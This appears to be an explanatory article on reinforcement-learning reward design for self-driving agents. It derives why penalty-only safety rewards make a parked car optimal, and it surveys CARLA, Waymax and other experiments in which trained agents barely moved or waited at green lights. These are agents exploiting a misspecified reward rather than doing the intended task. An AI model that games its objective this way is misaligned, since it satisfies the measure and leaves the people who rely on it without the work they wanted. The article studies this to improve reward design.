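# Safety-only rewards in reinforcement learning for driving, and why they make standing still optimal

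## How a driving agent is trained: rewards, simulators and simulated traffic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers use it to train programs to drive cars. Most of that training happens in simulation because it takes far more driving than anyone can safely collect on real roads (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026).

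Designers influence what a driving agent learns mainly through the reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of driving. One of the simplest in use subtracts a point when the car hits something or leaves the road, and gives zero otherwise. A safety-only reward like this is easy to write and defend, but it gives no credit for going anywhere, so a car that never moves can score as well as one that drives.

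### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually model driving as a Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. Time runs in small steps, often a tenth of a second. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the scene, and picks an action. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical version, in which the state holds the position, heading and velocity of every vehicle over the last few steps, plus a detailed map of the lanes, and the action is an acceleration and a steering angle. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s, and in practice a neural network computes it. After the agent picks an action, the simulator moves the scene forward by one step, and the agent receives the reward for that step, rₜ.

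One run from start to finish is an episode. Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of the whole episode and counts later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return, averaged over all the scenes and chance events the agent might meet. A lower γ gives a distant crash less weight. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) set γ to 0.92, so a penalty ten steps ahead counts for 0.43 of the same penalty now. *DriverGym* (Kothari, Perone and colleagues, 2021) used 0.80 for its reinforcement-learning baseline, which reduces that figure to 0.11. Ten steps in its simulator is one second of driving, so anything further off carried very little weight in that agent's return.

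Episodes tend to be short, from under ten seconds to about a minute, and many can end early. A collision usually ends the episode, and some designers also end it when the car fails to move for a set time, commonly 30 to 60 seconds. After an episode ends, the agent receives no more rewards or penalties.

Two training algorithms are common in driving research. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects driving experience with the current policy, makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past experience and uses it to estimate the return that follows each action. It then trains the policy to choose actions with high estimates more often, while keeping its choices somewhat random so that it continues to explore.

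In textbooks, a "stationary policy" is one that does not change with time, so the same state leads to the same action probabilities at step 5 and at step 500. A car following such a policy may well drive at 130 km/h. "Standing-still policy" is a clearer name for a policy that brings the car to rest and keeps it there. A theorem that an optimal stationary policy exists does not show whether standing still is optimal.

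### Simulators and closed loops

A planner, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car goes next, can be run on recorded traffic in two ways. In open-loop simulation, the car follows the human driver's recorded path regardless of what the planner proposes, and the test compares the proposal with the recording. In closed-loop simulation, the planner's output moves the car and so affects the next state, which an agent needs in order to learn from the consequences of its actions.

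Four simulators come up repeatedly. CARLA is an open-source simulator that renders towns photorealistically, with cameras, lidar and weather, which makes it slow. nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), is a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator of the same name that starts its scenes from real recordings by the self-driving company Waymo and represents them as objects on a map, with no camera images. PufferDrive also represents scenes as objects, and its appeal is speed. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports training at 300,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor. After about four minutes of training, its agents reached their goals 80 per cent of the time, which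 took about two days in Nocturne, an earlier simulator in the same line of work.

### Three ways to move the other cars

A simulated road needs other road users, and something has to decide how they move.

The simplest method is log replay, in which every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements regardless of what the learning car does. Lu and colleagues chose it because it keeps the surrounding traffic's behaviour human, and they used ten-second segments to limit how far the simulated scene could drift from the recording. If the learning car is not where the human driver was, the replayed cars cannot brake for it, which affects what researchers can learn from the simulation.

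Rule-based reactive traffic responds to the learner by formula. The most common formula is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce jams on German motorways. It sets a car's acceleration as

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

where a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap the driver would want at that moment. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. In traffic the last term takes over and the car brakes. The wanted gap s\* starts from a small minimum distance and grows with the car's own speed and with how fast it is closing on the car in front, so an IDM car begins to brake well before it reaches an obstacle. Treiber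 and colleagues built the model to be free of accidents. It is also a single-lane model with no rule for going round anything: behind a parked car, an IDM car stops at the minimum distance and waits.

In Waymax, an IDM car keeps to its recorded path and changes only its speed. In nuPlan, an IDM car follows the centre line of its lane, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements because their behaviour is harder to model.

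The remaining method is to learn the traffic. DriverGym lets users plug in neural networks trained on recordings, so that the other cars react roughly as the recorded drivers did. In self-play, copies of the policy under training drive all or most of the vehicles. Sisask and colleagues place 32 such vehicles, ranging in size from bicycle to bus, in a simulated 200-by-200-metre area of Tartu, Estonia. One network drives them all, but the parts of the reward are weighted differently for each vehicle, so some put avoiding collisions above nearly everything else and others give it little weight. The simulation also contains up to 48 parked vehicles, and pedestrians who walk fixed paths and react to nobody.

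### Measures of driving

Researchers train the agent with the reward but evaluate it with separate measures. The collision rate is the share of episodes in which the car's outline, seen from above, overlaps that of another object at any step. The off-road rate is the share in which the car leaves the drivable surface. Lu and colleagues combine the two into a failure rate. Waymax's collision measure counts every overlap, while nuPlan lowers a planner's score only for collisions that are the planner's fault. If another driver runs into a stopped car, Waymax therefore counts a collision, but nuPlan does not lower the score.

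Route progress is the distance the car covers along its intended route, usually given as a percentage of the distance the human driver covered in the recording. A car that never moves scores 0%, and one that goes beyond the human driver's last recorded position scores more than 100%.

Several benchmarks combine safety and progress in one score. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by an infraction penalty, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Agents that drive very differently can therefore get similar scores. On one set of CARLA test routes, Sisask and colleagues' Transformer network completed 84 per cent of the route on average with a penalty factor of 0.41, and their other network completed 56 per cent with a factor of 0.60. Their driving scores were 29 and 30 respectively.

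The closed-loop nuPlan score has two layers. The first is a weighted average of four measures:

- time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course (weight 5)
- progress along the route (weight 5)
- respect for the speed limit (weight 4)
- comfort (weight 2)

The benchmark then multiplies this average by factors for at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction and "making progress", any of which can be zero. A parked car could get full marks for everything in the average except progress. Those parts carry 11 of the 16 points of weight, so its average could be about 0.69, but the "making progress" factor can reduce its final score to zero.

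### What designers reward

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms of driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. How often each kind of term occurs is clearest for CARLA, where Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, went through around 100 papers. Counting the references they list under each term gives these totals:

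| Reward term | What it rewards or penalises | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or object | 72 |
| Speed control | Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Deviation | Drifting from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading | Pointing along the lane | 31 |
| Goal | Reaching the destination | 26 |
| Travel | Moving forward along the way | 14 |
| Off-road | Leaving the drivable area | 9 |

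Nearly all researchers penalise collisions, but few penalise only collisions. Of the 72 papers with a collision term, the same survey also lists 57 under speed control, goal or travel. The other 15 are not all safety-only, since several add terms for lane keeping or smooth steering. The survey also lists 11 papers that end the episode when the car does not move, presumably because researchers had seen the car stay still or feared that it would.

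The safety-only reward drops everything except safety. In its binary form it is

r = −1 if the car collides or leaves the road, and r = 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues use exactly this reward. They combine it with imitation of human drivers and require the expected return to be at least zero. Because the reward at each step is at most zero, only a policy that never commits an infraction can meet this condition. Fu and colleagues subtract one point for a collision and another for being off the road, which they say is "for simplicity". In the main reward of Lu and colleagues, the penalty begins when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and it grows as the distance shrinks. This is still a safety-only reward, because it is never positive and depends only on collisions, near-collisions and the edge of the road.

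The binary rule is attractive because it fits on one line and nobody disputes that a car should avoid crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues grant that a bare collision penalty is easy to interpret, but object that it treats a low-speed bump like hitting a pedestrian at speed. The bigger advantage is that the designer needs no theory of good driving. It is very hard to write a formula for how long to wait at a junction or how close to pass a cyclist, and Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a hand-written reward can capture such things at all. Lu and colleagues say they side-step the problem by having the agent learn to drive through imitation, so that the reward "only needs to encode safety constraints".

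A training run may not find the behaviour that its reward makes optimal. Fu and colleagues trained their reinforcement-learning agents on the two penalties alone, yet the agents did not stop. Tested among IDM traffic, they covered 178 per cent of the human driver's distance if they had trained with IDM traffic and 215 per cent if they had trained with log replay. They also collided in 5 to 6.5 per cent of episodes and left the road in about 4 per cent, so their average return was below zero, the maximum possible under this reward.

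## Why standing still maximises a reward made only of penalties

In the Waymax paper, agents trained only on two penalties drove a long way and scored below zero on average. A car that stopped safely and that nobody ran into would have scored exactly zero. The proof that no policy can score higher is a few lines long and holds for any learning algorithm or neural network.

### The derivation

Under a safety-only reward, every rₜ is zero or negative. The discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on are all positive, so an episode's return, the weighted sum of its rewards, cannot exceed 0. A policy's expected return is an average over episodes, so it cannot exceed 0 either.

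A parked car stays on the road and, if nobody hits it, has no collisions. Its reward is 0 at every step, so its return is 0. Since no policy can score higher, standing still is optimal.

Any policy with a nonzero chance of a crash has an expected return below 0, because some of its episodes have negative returns and none has a positive return to offset them. A moving car can match the parked one only if it never incurs a penalty in any situation it might encounter. The optimal policies are exactly the penalty-free ones, and they all score 0, whether the car drives flawlessly across town, never leaves its space, or circles an empty car park until the episode ends.

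Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a quick check that exposes the problem. They compare a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway, a vehicle that stays parked, and a drive that reaches its destination. Almost anyone would rank the crash last and the arrival first. The binary safety-only reward gives them −1, 0 and 0, so the crash correctly ranks last, but staying parked ties with arriving. Knox and colleagues also warn that any outcome the designer leaves out has no effect on the reward, and here the designer left out arriving.

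Parking would still be optimal if the car received +1 for every step without a crash instead of penalties, because a parked car would receive the maximum reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, has an example that also rewards only avoiding failure, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a hinged pole upright. The designer can give −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise, or +1 for every step on which it stays up. Both versions work because keeping the pole up is the whole task, whereas avoiding failure is only part of what a designer wants from a car.

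### Driving against parking, in numbers

Suppose that a collision costs 1, that a driven trip ends in a crash with probability p, and that another vehicle hits a parked car with probability q. Leaving discounting aside for the moment, the expected returns are

driving: −p  
parking: −q

With p = 0.01 and q = 0, driving earns −0.01 and parking earns 0. A driver ten times as careful earns −0.001, which is still less than parking earns. Parking earns more whenever q is smaller than p. The size of q depends on the surrounding traffic, especially on whether the other vehicles can brake.

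Raising the collision penalty in response to an agent that crashes often only increases parking's advantage over driving. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 1, driving earns −10 and parking still earns 0.

The same arithmetic applies to part of a trip. Suppose the chance of a crash is 0.0001 at each step. The total chance is then about 0.01 over 100 steps, 0.005 over 50 and 0.001 over 10. Each further step of driving lowers the expected return a little, so the expected return is highest when the car doesn't drive at all.

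Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another. The machine's objective includes only some of these attributes. If its optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could still improve its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so the optimisation would not have converged.

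In driving, a safety-only reward counts safety and leaves out distance. The two trade off because, as Abouelazm and colleagues observe, risk rises as soon as a vehicle leaves standstill. The minimum distance is zero. The theorem does not fit this case exactly, because it requires an objective that keeps rising as the counted attributes improve, and a safety-only reward cannot rise above 0. A driver with no crash risk would gain nothing by giving up distance. The theorem is therefore an analogy here, and the proof is the direct derivation.

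### Conditions on the parked car

The derivation assumes three things about the car:

- It can come to rest without crashing or leaving the road.
- Being at rest costs nothing.
- Nobody hits it once it has stopped.

Some designers add penalties to discourage standing still. Abouelazm and colleagues cite papers that subtract a little at every step, and others that penalise a speed of zero. Suppose that each step before arrival carries a penalty of 0.001 and an episode lasts 100 steps. A parked car then loses 0.1, while a car that arrives after 50 steps loses 0.05 for time and about 0.01 for crash risk. Driving now gives the higher total reward, but the reward no longer measures only safety.

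Ending the episode when the car fails to move does not discourage standing still if the ending carries no penalty of its own. The parked car's return is 0 whether the episode ends early or runs to its full length.

Designers can also prevent the car from stopping. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a simulated car has a minimum speed above zero, partly because "standing still is an excellent method for avoiding collisions". That car's reward at each step was its speed, so the reward already favoured moving. With a safety-only reward, a minimum speed would keep the car moving but would still not reward progress, so the best policy might be to crawl or to drive in circles somewhere empty.

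Whether others hit the car depends partly on where it stops. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) distinguish several meanings of "safe" in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. A robot has passive safety if it never collides while moving, but it may still stop where others cannot avoid it. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend might be passively safe, but its q could be high. For q to be zero, the car has to leave enough room and other drivers have to brake in time.

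Whether parking is optimal then depends largely on which collisions the reward penalises. If it penalises every overlap, as in the Waymax paper, the parked car loses a point when someone else drives into it. A designer might think this unfair and penalise only collisions that are the car's own fault. That change makes the flaw worse, because a legally parked car is hardly ever at fault, so q drops out of the comparison and parking becomes optimal even among careless drivers.

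Mitsch and colleagues prove both safety and liveness, which here means that a robot obeying their safety rules can still reach its waypoints and get through intersections. Liveness needs a separate proof because a robot can be safe without it. A reward made only of safety terms therefore doesn't cover liveness.

### A penalty that grows with closeness

The binary reward is crude, and a designer might hope that a smoother one would behave better. The reward of Lu and colleagues adds two parts together at each step:

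other vehicles: min(d − 1, 0)  
road edge: −1 − e, limited to the range from −2 to 0

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and e is the distance to the road's edge, negative while the car is on the road and positive once it is off. The first part is 0 at 3 metres from the nearest vehicle, −0.6 at 40 centimetres, and −1 at contact. The second part is 0 while the car stays at least a metre inside the edge, −1 at the edge, and −2 when it is a metre or more beyond the edge.

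A car stopped in the middle of a wide road, more than a metre from everything, gets a reward of 0 + 0 at every step. This is the maximum, so the same derivation applies.

The smoother, distance-based reward makes it harder for a driver to match the parked car's score. A driver who passes a double-parked van with 60 centimetres to spare and touches nothing gets 0 under the binary reward. The distance-based reward subtracts 0.4 at each step of the pass, so a ten-step pass loses 4 points before discounting, four times the penalty for a single step of contact. Such passes are common in ordinary driving on narrow streets.

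A stationary car can also be penalised for being too close to its neighbour. If it rests 60 centimetres away, it receives a penalty of 0.4 at every step until it moves. Moving 40 centimetres further away ends the penalty, and going beyond that gains nothing. If the car is boxed in, colliding can score better than standing still. With a discount factor of 0.92, an endless run of 0.4-point penalties adds up to 5 points, while bumping the neighbour at once would incur a penalty of about 1 in a simulator that ends the episode at the first collision.

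### What discounting adds

A penalty k steps in the future counts for γᵏ of its full size. With a factor of 0.99, a crash 100 steps away costs 0.37 instead of 1. The factor of 0.92 that Lu and colleagues used shrinks distant crashes far more:

| Steps until the crash | Cost with γ = 0.99 | Cost with γ = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.0002 |
| 200 | 0.13 | less than 0.0000001 |

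Delay therefore raises the return even when it doesn't make a crash less likely. Suppose a car is 100 steps from a junction where it has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing. With γ = 0.99 and a crash penalty of −1, that risk lowers its expected return by 0.0037. At half the speed, the car reaches the junction after 200 steps, and the same risk lowers its expected return by only 0.0013. The pole-balancing example works the same way when the designer gives −1 for a fall and discounts it, because a later fall then reduces the return by less. This is the right incentive for balancing a pole, but it also slightly rewards a car for dawdling.

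When parking carries some risk, discounting can determine whether driving or parking scores higher. Suppose p and q are both 0.01, and the driver's crash would come after 50 steps and the parked car's after 200. Without discounting, driving and parking have the same expected return. With γ = 0.99, the expected return is −0.0061 for driving and −0.0013 for parking.

If q is zero, parking has the highest return at any discount factor, because a discounted zero is still zero. The discount factor does change the size of parking's advantage. At γ = 0.92, a risky junction 100 steps away lowers the value of driving on by about two millionths of a point, which a learning algorithm could hardly detect among the random variation between episodes. An agent trained this way has little reason to brake until the danger is close.

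Knox and colleagues leave discounting out of their own comparisons. They note that, in the usual view, the definition of a task with a definite end should not include discounting, although nearly all the driving papers they read use it to help the learning algorithm. On that view, the incentive to delay a crash is a side effect of training, since a crash after ten seconds is as bad for anyone in the car as a crash now. The end of the episode creates a similar incentive with or without discounting, because a crash that the car postpones past the last step never enters the return.

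### How the tie with perfect driving breaks

When a reward consists only of penalties, driving perfectly and staying parked both score zero, the maximum. A learner could in theory end up doing either, but staying parked is easier to learn.

One reason is the random noise that algorithms such as SAC keep in the agent's actions. At 50 km/h, a heading error of 2 degrees that lasts for one second moves the car about half a metre sideways. At walking pace the same error moves it about 5 centimetres, and at a standstill it has no effect. Random acceleration can still make a parked car creep, but it takes a while to do damage. The same noise therefore leads to larger penalties for a fast car than for a slow one, and a policy that would drive perfectly without noise scores below 0 with it.

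Lack of skill matters more at the start of training, when the network steers badly and p may be closer to 0.5 than to 0.01. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes how, even when agents are rewarded for reaching a goal, their estimates of future return can become too low if they are much more likely to hit a road edge than reach the goal. Most actions then seem to turn out badly, and training makes some of them, such as accelerating harder, less likely. The paper suggests making sure that agents receive enough positive signals early in training, but a safety-only reward provides none.

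Knox and colleagues discuss a related problem with rewards that do give credit for driving. If the collision penalty is large, an agent may correctly learn that it is not yet good enough to drive and get stuck in a "conservative local optimum of not moving". They suggest, among other remedies, starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the agent improves. Both make sense if driving well scores more than parking, because the agent then gains by improving. Under a safety-only reward, parking is a global optimum, so a more skilful driver can at most match its score.

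In real traffic, even the best driving may be unable to match the reward for standing still. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, consider a car on a highway that is surrounded by other cars and cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. They conclude that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot", and they build a model of blame instead. If every collision counts, a car that enters such a highway has p above zero no matter how well it drives, so its expected reward is lower than if it had stood still.

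This does not guarantee that a given training run will end in parking, though some have. Once an agent stops crashing in its training scenes, its reward is always zero, which pushes it towards neither stopping nor driving. This may partly explain why the agent in *V-Max* (2025), which lost points only for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, still covered 79 per cent of the human driver's distance, compared with 165 per cent when the reward included a progress term.

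### Starting at speed

Many training episodes begin in the middle of recorded traffic, with the car already moving. The car must stop before it can stand still, and it may crash while stopping. Let s be the chance of that crash, and let p now be the risk of driving on for the rest of the episode. Stopping then earns −s − (1 − s)q. If q is zero, stopping is better whenever s is smaller than p.

How large s is depends on who is behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a formula for the gap a following car needs so that it will not hit the car in front, however hard that car brakes within a stated limit:

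gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the follower's speed and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The follower takes ρ seconds to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

If both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the follower needs a gap of 56.5 metres, and few drivers leave that much. But the learning car can brake more gently, and if it slows at a steady 2 metres per second squared, the same follower needs only about 6 metres. An agent with a safety-only reward and enough time would therefore do best to slow down gently, or to drive on until it reached a lay-by or the traffic behind thinned out, and then stop for good. Slowing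 in the wrong place can cause a crash, as in one scenario that Lu and colleagues illustrate, where a car trained by reinforcement learning alone slowed in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind.

The agent often has little time to stop. The gentle stop from 20 metres per second takes ten seconds and 100 metres, and the segments that Lu and colleagues used last only ten seconds. With so little road left to drive, p may be smaller than s, in which case the safety-only reward favours driving on. In a longer episode with a quiet place to pull over, the same agent would score higher by parking.

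## Experiments in which driving agents stopped

Several agents trained in CARLA have ended up barely moving. Some of their rewards only penalised danger, which made standing still optimal. Others rewarded driving, and the agents stopped even though a competent driver would have received more reward. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but better training can only help when driving earns more reward than standing still.

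### Agents that lost points only for collisions

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared its own reward with fourteen others on Town 2, a small CARLA map with single-lane roads, T-junctions and traffic lights. Two of the baselines, TIRL-SAC and TIRL-PPO, were trained with the SAC and PPO algorithms on the simplest safety-only reward, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. An episode ended when the car hit something, strayed more than three metres from the lane centre, or stayed below 1 km/h for 90 seconds, but this reward penalised only the collision.

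The agents had the information they needed to drive: a bird's-eye image of the road and traffic, their own speed and steering, and the next points along the route. Training lasted a million steps, and each result is an average over three training runs that differ only in their random numbers. A trip counts as successful if the car reaches its goal without a collision.

| Reward | What it pays for movement | Average speed | Distance per episode | Successful trips |
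|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, SAC | nothing | 0.37 km/h | 4.7 m | 0% |
| Collision penalty, PPO | nothing | 0.43 km/h | 14.8 m | 0% |
| LORD | nothing | 0.17 km/h | 45 m | 0% |
| LORD with a speed term | speed | 18.9 km/h | 1,783 m | 67% |
| ASAP-RL, PPO | progress and overtaking | 1.25 km/h | 28 m | 0% |
| VLM-RL | a suitable speed | 19.3 km/h | 2,028 m | 93% |
| DriveMind | a suitable speed | 19.4 km/h | 2,083 m | 97% |

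The SAC agents covered about one car length per episode. Wasif and colleagues explain that with no incentive to move forward, "the optimal strategy is often to stay stationary", which agrees with the derivation.

The baseline figures had appeared before in *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), which tested thirteen of the baselines alongside its own method, the fourteenth. For all fourteen, the two papers report the same average speed, route completion, distance, collision speed and success rate, apart from rounding. Reinforcement learning involves too much chance for fresh training runs to match this closely. The two papers almost certainly report the same runs, so the evidence for each algorithm is three seeds, not six. The reuse also casts doubt on the statement by Wasif and colleagues that every baseline shares DriveMind's network and settings, since *VLM-RL* gave its agents the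 next 15 route points and DriveMind receives 10.

At the end of training in the earlier paper, the SAC agents averaged 0.01 km/h and moved 21 centimetres per episode, while the PPO agents averaged 0.26 km/h and moved about three metres. The test speeds are a little higher, probably because Huang and colleagues tested the best saved version of each agent.

The collision-only reward would have scored the VLM-RL agents, which completed the most routes, far below the SAC agents, which moved 21 centimetres. At the end of training, the SAC agents collided in 1.3 per cent of episodes and the PPO agents in 12 per cent. The VLM-RL agents, which drove 1,780 metres per episode, collided in 68 per cent. The first collision ends the episode, so an agent can lose at most one point. Ignoring discounting, the collision-only reward therefore averages −0.013 for the SAC agents and −0.68 for the VLM-RL agents.

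Huang and colleagues put 20 other cars in the town, all on CARLA's autopilot, which obeys traffic lights and does basic collision avoidance. This made stopping in the road safer, because the other cars would usually brake. The 1.3 per cent includes any collisions that the SAC agents caused themselves, so it is a rough upper limit on how often they were hit.

No behaviour scores above zero under this reward, so standing still is a global optimum as long as nobody hits the car. Huang and colleagues call it "a local optimum" and treat the stopping as an exploration problem. They are right that a rare penalty teaches an agent very little about how to drive, but even an agent that explored every street in Town 2 would not have found a behaviour that scored higher.

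### Penalising scenes that look like a crash

*LORD* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the collision signal with a score from a large pretrained model. The paper argues that "drive safely" is too vague for such a model to recognise in a scene, whereas a collision is concrete. The reward is therefore based on a sentence describing the unwanted state, such as "a collision is happening". The model converts the sentence and the current scene into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the lists measures how well they match. The reward at each step is 1 minus that similarity, so it is higher when the scene looks less like a crash.

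In the Town 2 comparison, LORD agents averaged 0.17 km/h and completed no trips. When a speed term was added to the reward, they averaged 18.9 km/h and succeeded on 67 per cent of trips. The speed term is the only intended difference between the two rewards, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the table. However, the share of training episodes with a collision rose from 9.5 to 92 per cent, and in testing the agents with the speed term had the highest collision speed of any in the comparison, 2.8 km/h.

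LORD's reward depends on everything in the picture and is usually above zero, so it is not strictly a safety-only reward and the derivation does not apply exactly. Wasif and colleagues also print the formula without the 1, as minus the similarity. The missing constant affects which behaviour is best only because episodes can end early. With the 1 included, every further step adds to the total reward, so an agent benefits from avoiding anything that ends the episode, including the 90-second limit on standing still. Without it, every further step lowers the total whenever the similarity is positive, so ending the episode early keeps the total higher, even if it ends in a crash. With either formula, moving increases the reward only if it happens to make the scene look less like a collision.

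LORD agents did drive in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, which used Highway-env, a simplified motorway simulator in which the agent chooses among changes of lane and speed. With scenes described in text, the LORD agent covered 682 metres on average and had no collisions in 17 test runs. A control agent covered 610 metres, although its only reward was a constant one for surviving. Ye and colleagues also scored each run with the reward from GRAD, an earlier method for the same simulator, which gives 0.2 points per step for surviving, plus a bonus for speed that starts at 20 metres per second. The control agent averaged 6.39 points per run, about 6 of them for surviving 30 steps, so its speed can hardly have exceeded 20 metres per second. Presumably the available speeds went no lower, and the agent drove because it could not stop. Adding a speed term to LORD raised the distance to 926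 metres and lowered the number of collision-free runs from 17 to 16.

In Town 2, Huang and colleagues also tested VLM-RM, which rewards a scene for resembling a target such as "a car is driving safely" instead of penalizing danger. Its agents also barely moved, averaging 0.20 km/h. Changing a penalty into a positive reward therefore does not get a car moving if the model scores a parked car as highly as a moving one.

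DriveMind's agents almost stopped when Wasif and colleagues removed the part of the reward that multiplies scores for speed, lane position, heading and stability. The average speed fell from 19.4 to 0.58 km/h and the success rate from 97 per cent to zero. They call this part a "critical safety veto", but the agents' main problem without it was that they barely moved. The test does not show the effect of the speed score alone, because it removed all four scores at once. When they removed the language-based part instead, the agents still averaged 17.6 km/h and succeeded on 67 per cent of trips.

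### Agents that stopped although driving paid

The ASAP-RL baseline averaged only 1.25 km/h, even though it was rewarded for moving. According to Wasif and colleagues, its reward function gives the agent 1 point per unit of distance along the route and 2 for overtaking, and subtracts 5 for a collision and 3 for leaving the road.

Wasif and colleagues' description of the agent contradicts their own table. They write that it "drives aggressively yet unsafely", and add in an appendix that it favours higher speeds and overtaking. In the table, it moves at about a quarter of walking pace, covers 28 metres and completes no trips. Huang and colleagues, with the same figures, call the driving overly cautious, which is consistent with the table. Wasif and colleagues may have described the behaviour the reward is meant to encourage instead of the behaviour they measured.

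If the formula counts distance in metres, five metres of progress offset a collision, and a two-kilometre drive would earn roughly 2,000 points. The agent earned about 28 points for its 28 metres. It had not found the best behaviour under its reward, so its near-standstill was a failure of learning.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, document a similar failure in more detail. They reproduced Roach, a widely used reinforcement-learning planner for CARLA that trains with PPO. Its reward adds up terms for being close to a desired speed, position and orientation. Hand-written rules calculate these desired values. They trained five agents per setting and tested each three times on 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long, with staged hazards.

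Raising PPO's mini-batch size from 256 to 1,024 lowered the driving score of agents trained with the Roach reward from 34 out of 100 to 2. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded driving steps that PPO averages over for each adjustment of the network. At the larger size, the agents did not drive at all on many routes. A stationary car in the middle of its lane, pointing the right way, still collected good rewards for position and orientation and lost only the reward for speed. By the end of training, the agents had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

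Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger mini-batches make an agent more likely to stay in a local optimum, because they reduce the random variation between updates that can help an agent escape. Slower learning may also have contributed. To enlarge the mini-batch, they collected four times as many driving steps before each round of updates, so if the total amount of driving stayed the same, the agents received only a quarter as many updates. But with their own reward, which is given for completing the route, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38, so fewer updates do not ruin training in general.

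The evidence that the agents stopped at the larger mini-batch size is Jaeger and colleagues' observation of them, since a very low driving score does not prove that a car stood still. Roach's score also fell to 2 when they raised its learning rate 25-fold, and they describe that policy only as degenerate.

Some Roach agents also learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a waiting car receives the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and turn green only briefly, so an agent that waited through the green lost a little reward and then collected the full amount again during the next red. Many of these agents stopped doing this with further training, but the final agents still slowed down as they approached a green light, presumably because it might then turn red before they reached it.

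### Why beginners stop

An agent that cannot yet drive may be right to stop, even when its reward favours skilled driving. Suppose that a finished trip pays w, a crash costs 1, and a driven trip ends in a crash with probability p. Nobody hits a parked car, so q is 0. The expected returns are

driving: (1 − p)w − p  
parking: 0

Driving is better only if w is greater than p/(1 − p). How large w has to be depends heavily on how well the agent drives:

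| Chance of a crash | w must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 |

If an agent crashes on half its trips early in training, driving is better than parking only when the reward for finishing a trip, w, is larger than the penalty for a crash. With w = 0.5 and a crash penalty of 1, this agent expects −0.25 per trip from driving and 0 from parking. An agent that crashes on one trip in a hundred expects 0.485 from driving under the same reward. The first agent would have to drive to become that good, but each update makes it less likely to drive. Once it has settled into parking, it gets almost no driving experience, so its crash probability, p, stays high.

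Raising the crash penalty makes the problem worse. If the penalty is 5, the beginner needs w to exceed 5. Özkaya and Gauger (2026), in *Optimal Reward Shaping*, describe this effect in a related task, teaching a simulated car to park between two others. When the collision penalty is too harsh, the agent can become what they call a "cautious coward", which freezes or manoeuvres well away from the parking space. Their reward includes a small penalty at every time step to discourage this. It also penalises switching between forward, stationary and reverse, which favours staying still because a car that never moves never incurs that penalty.

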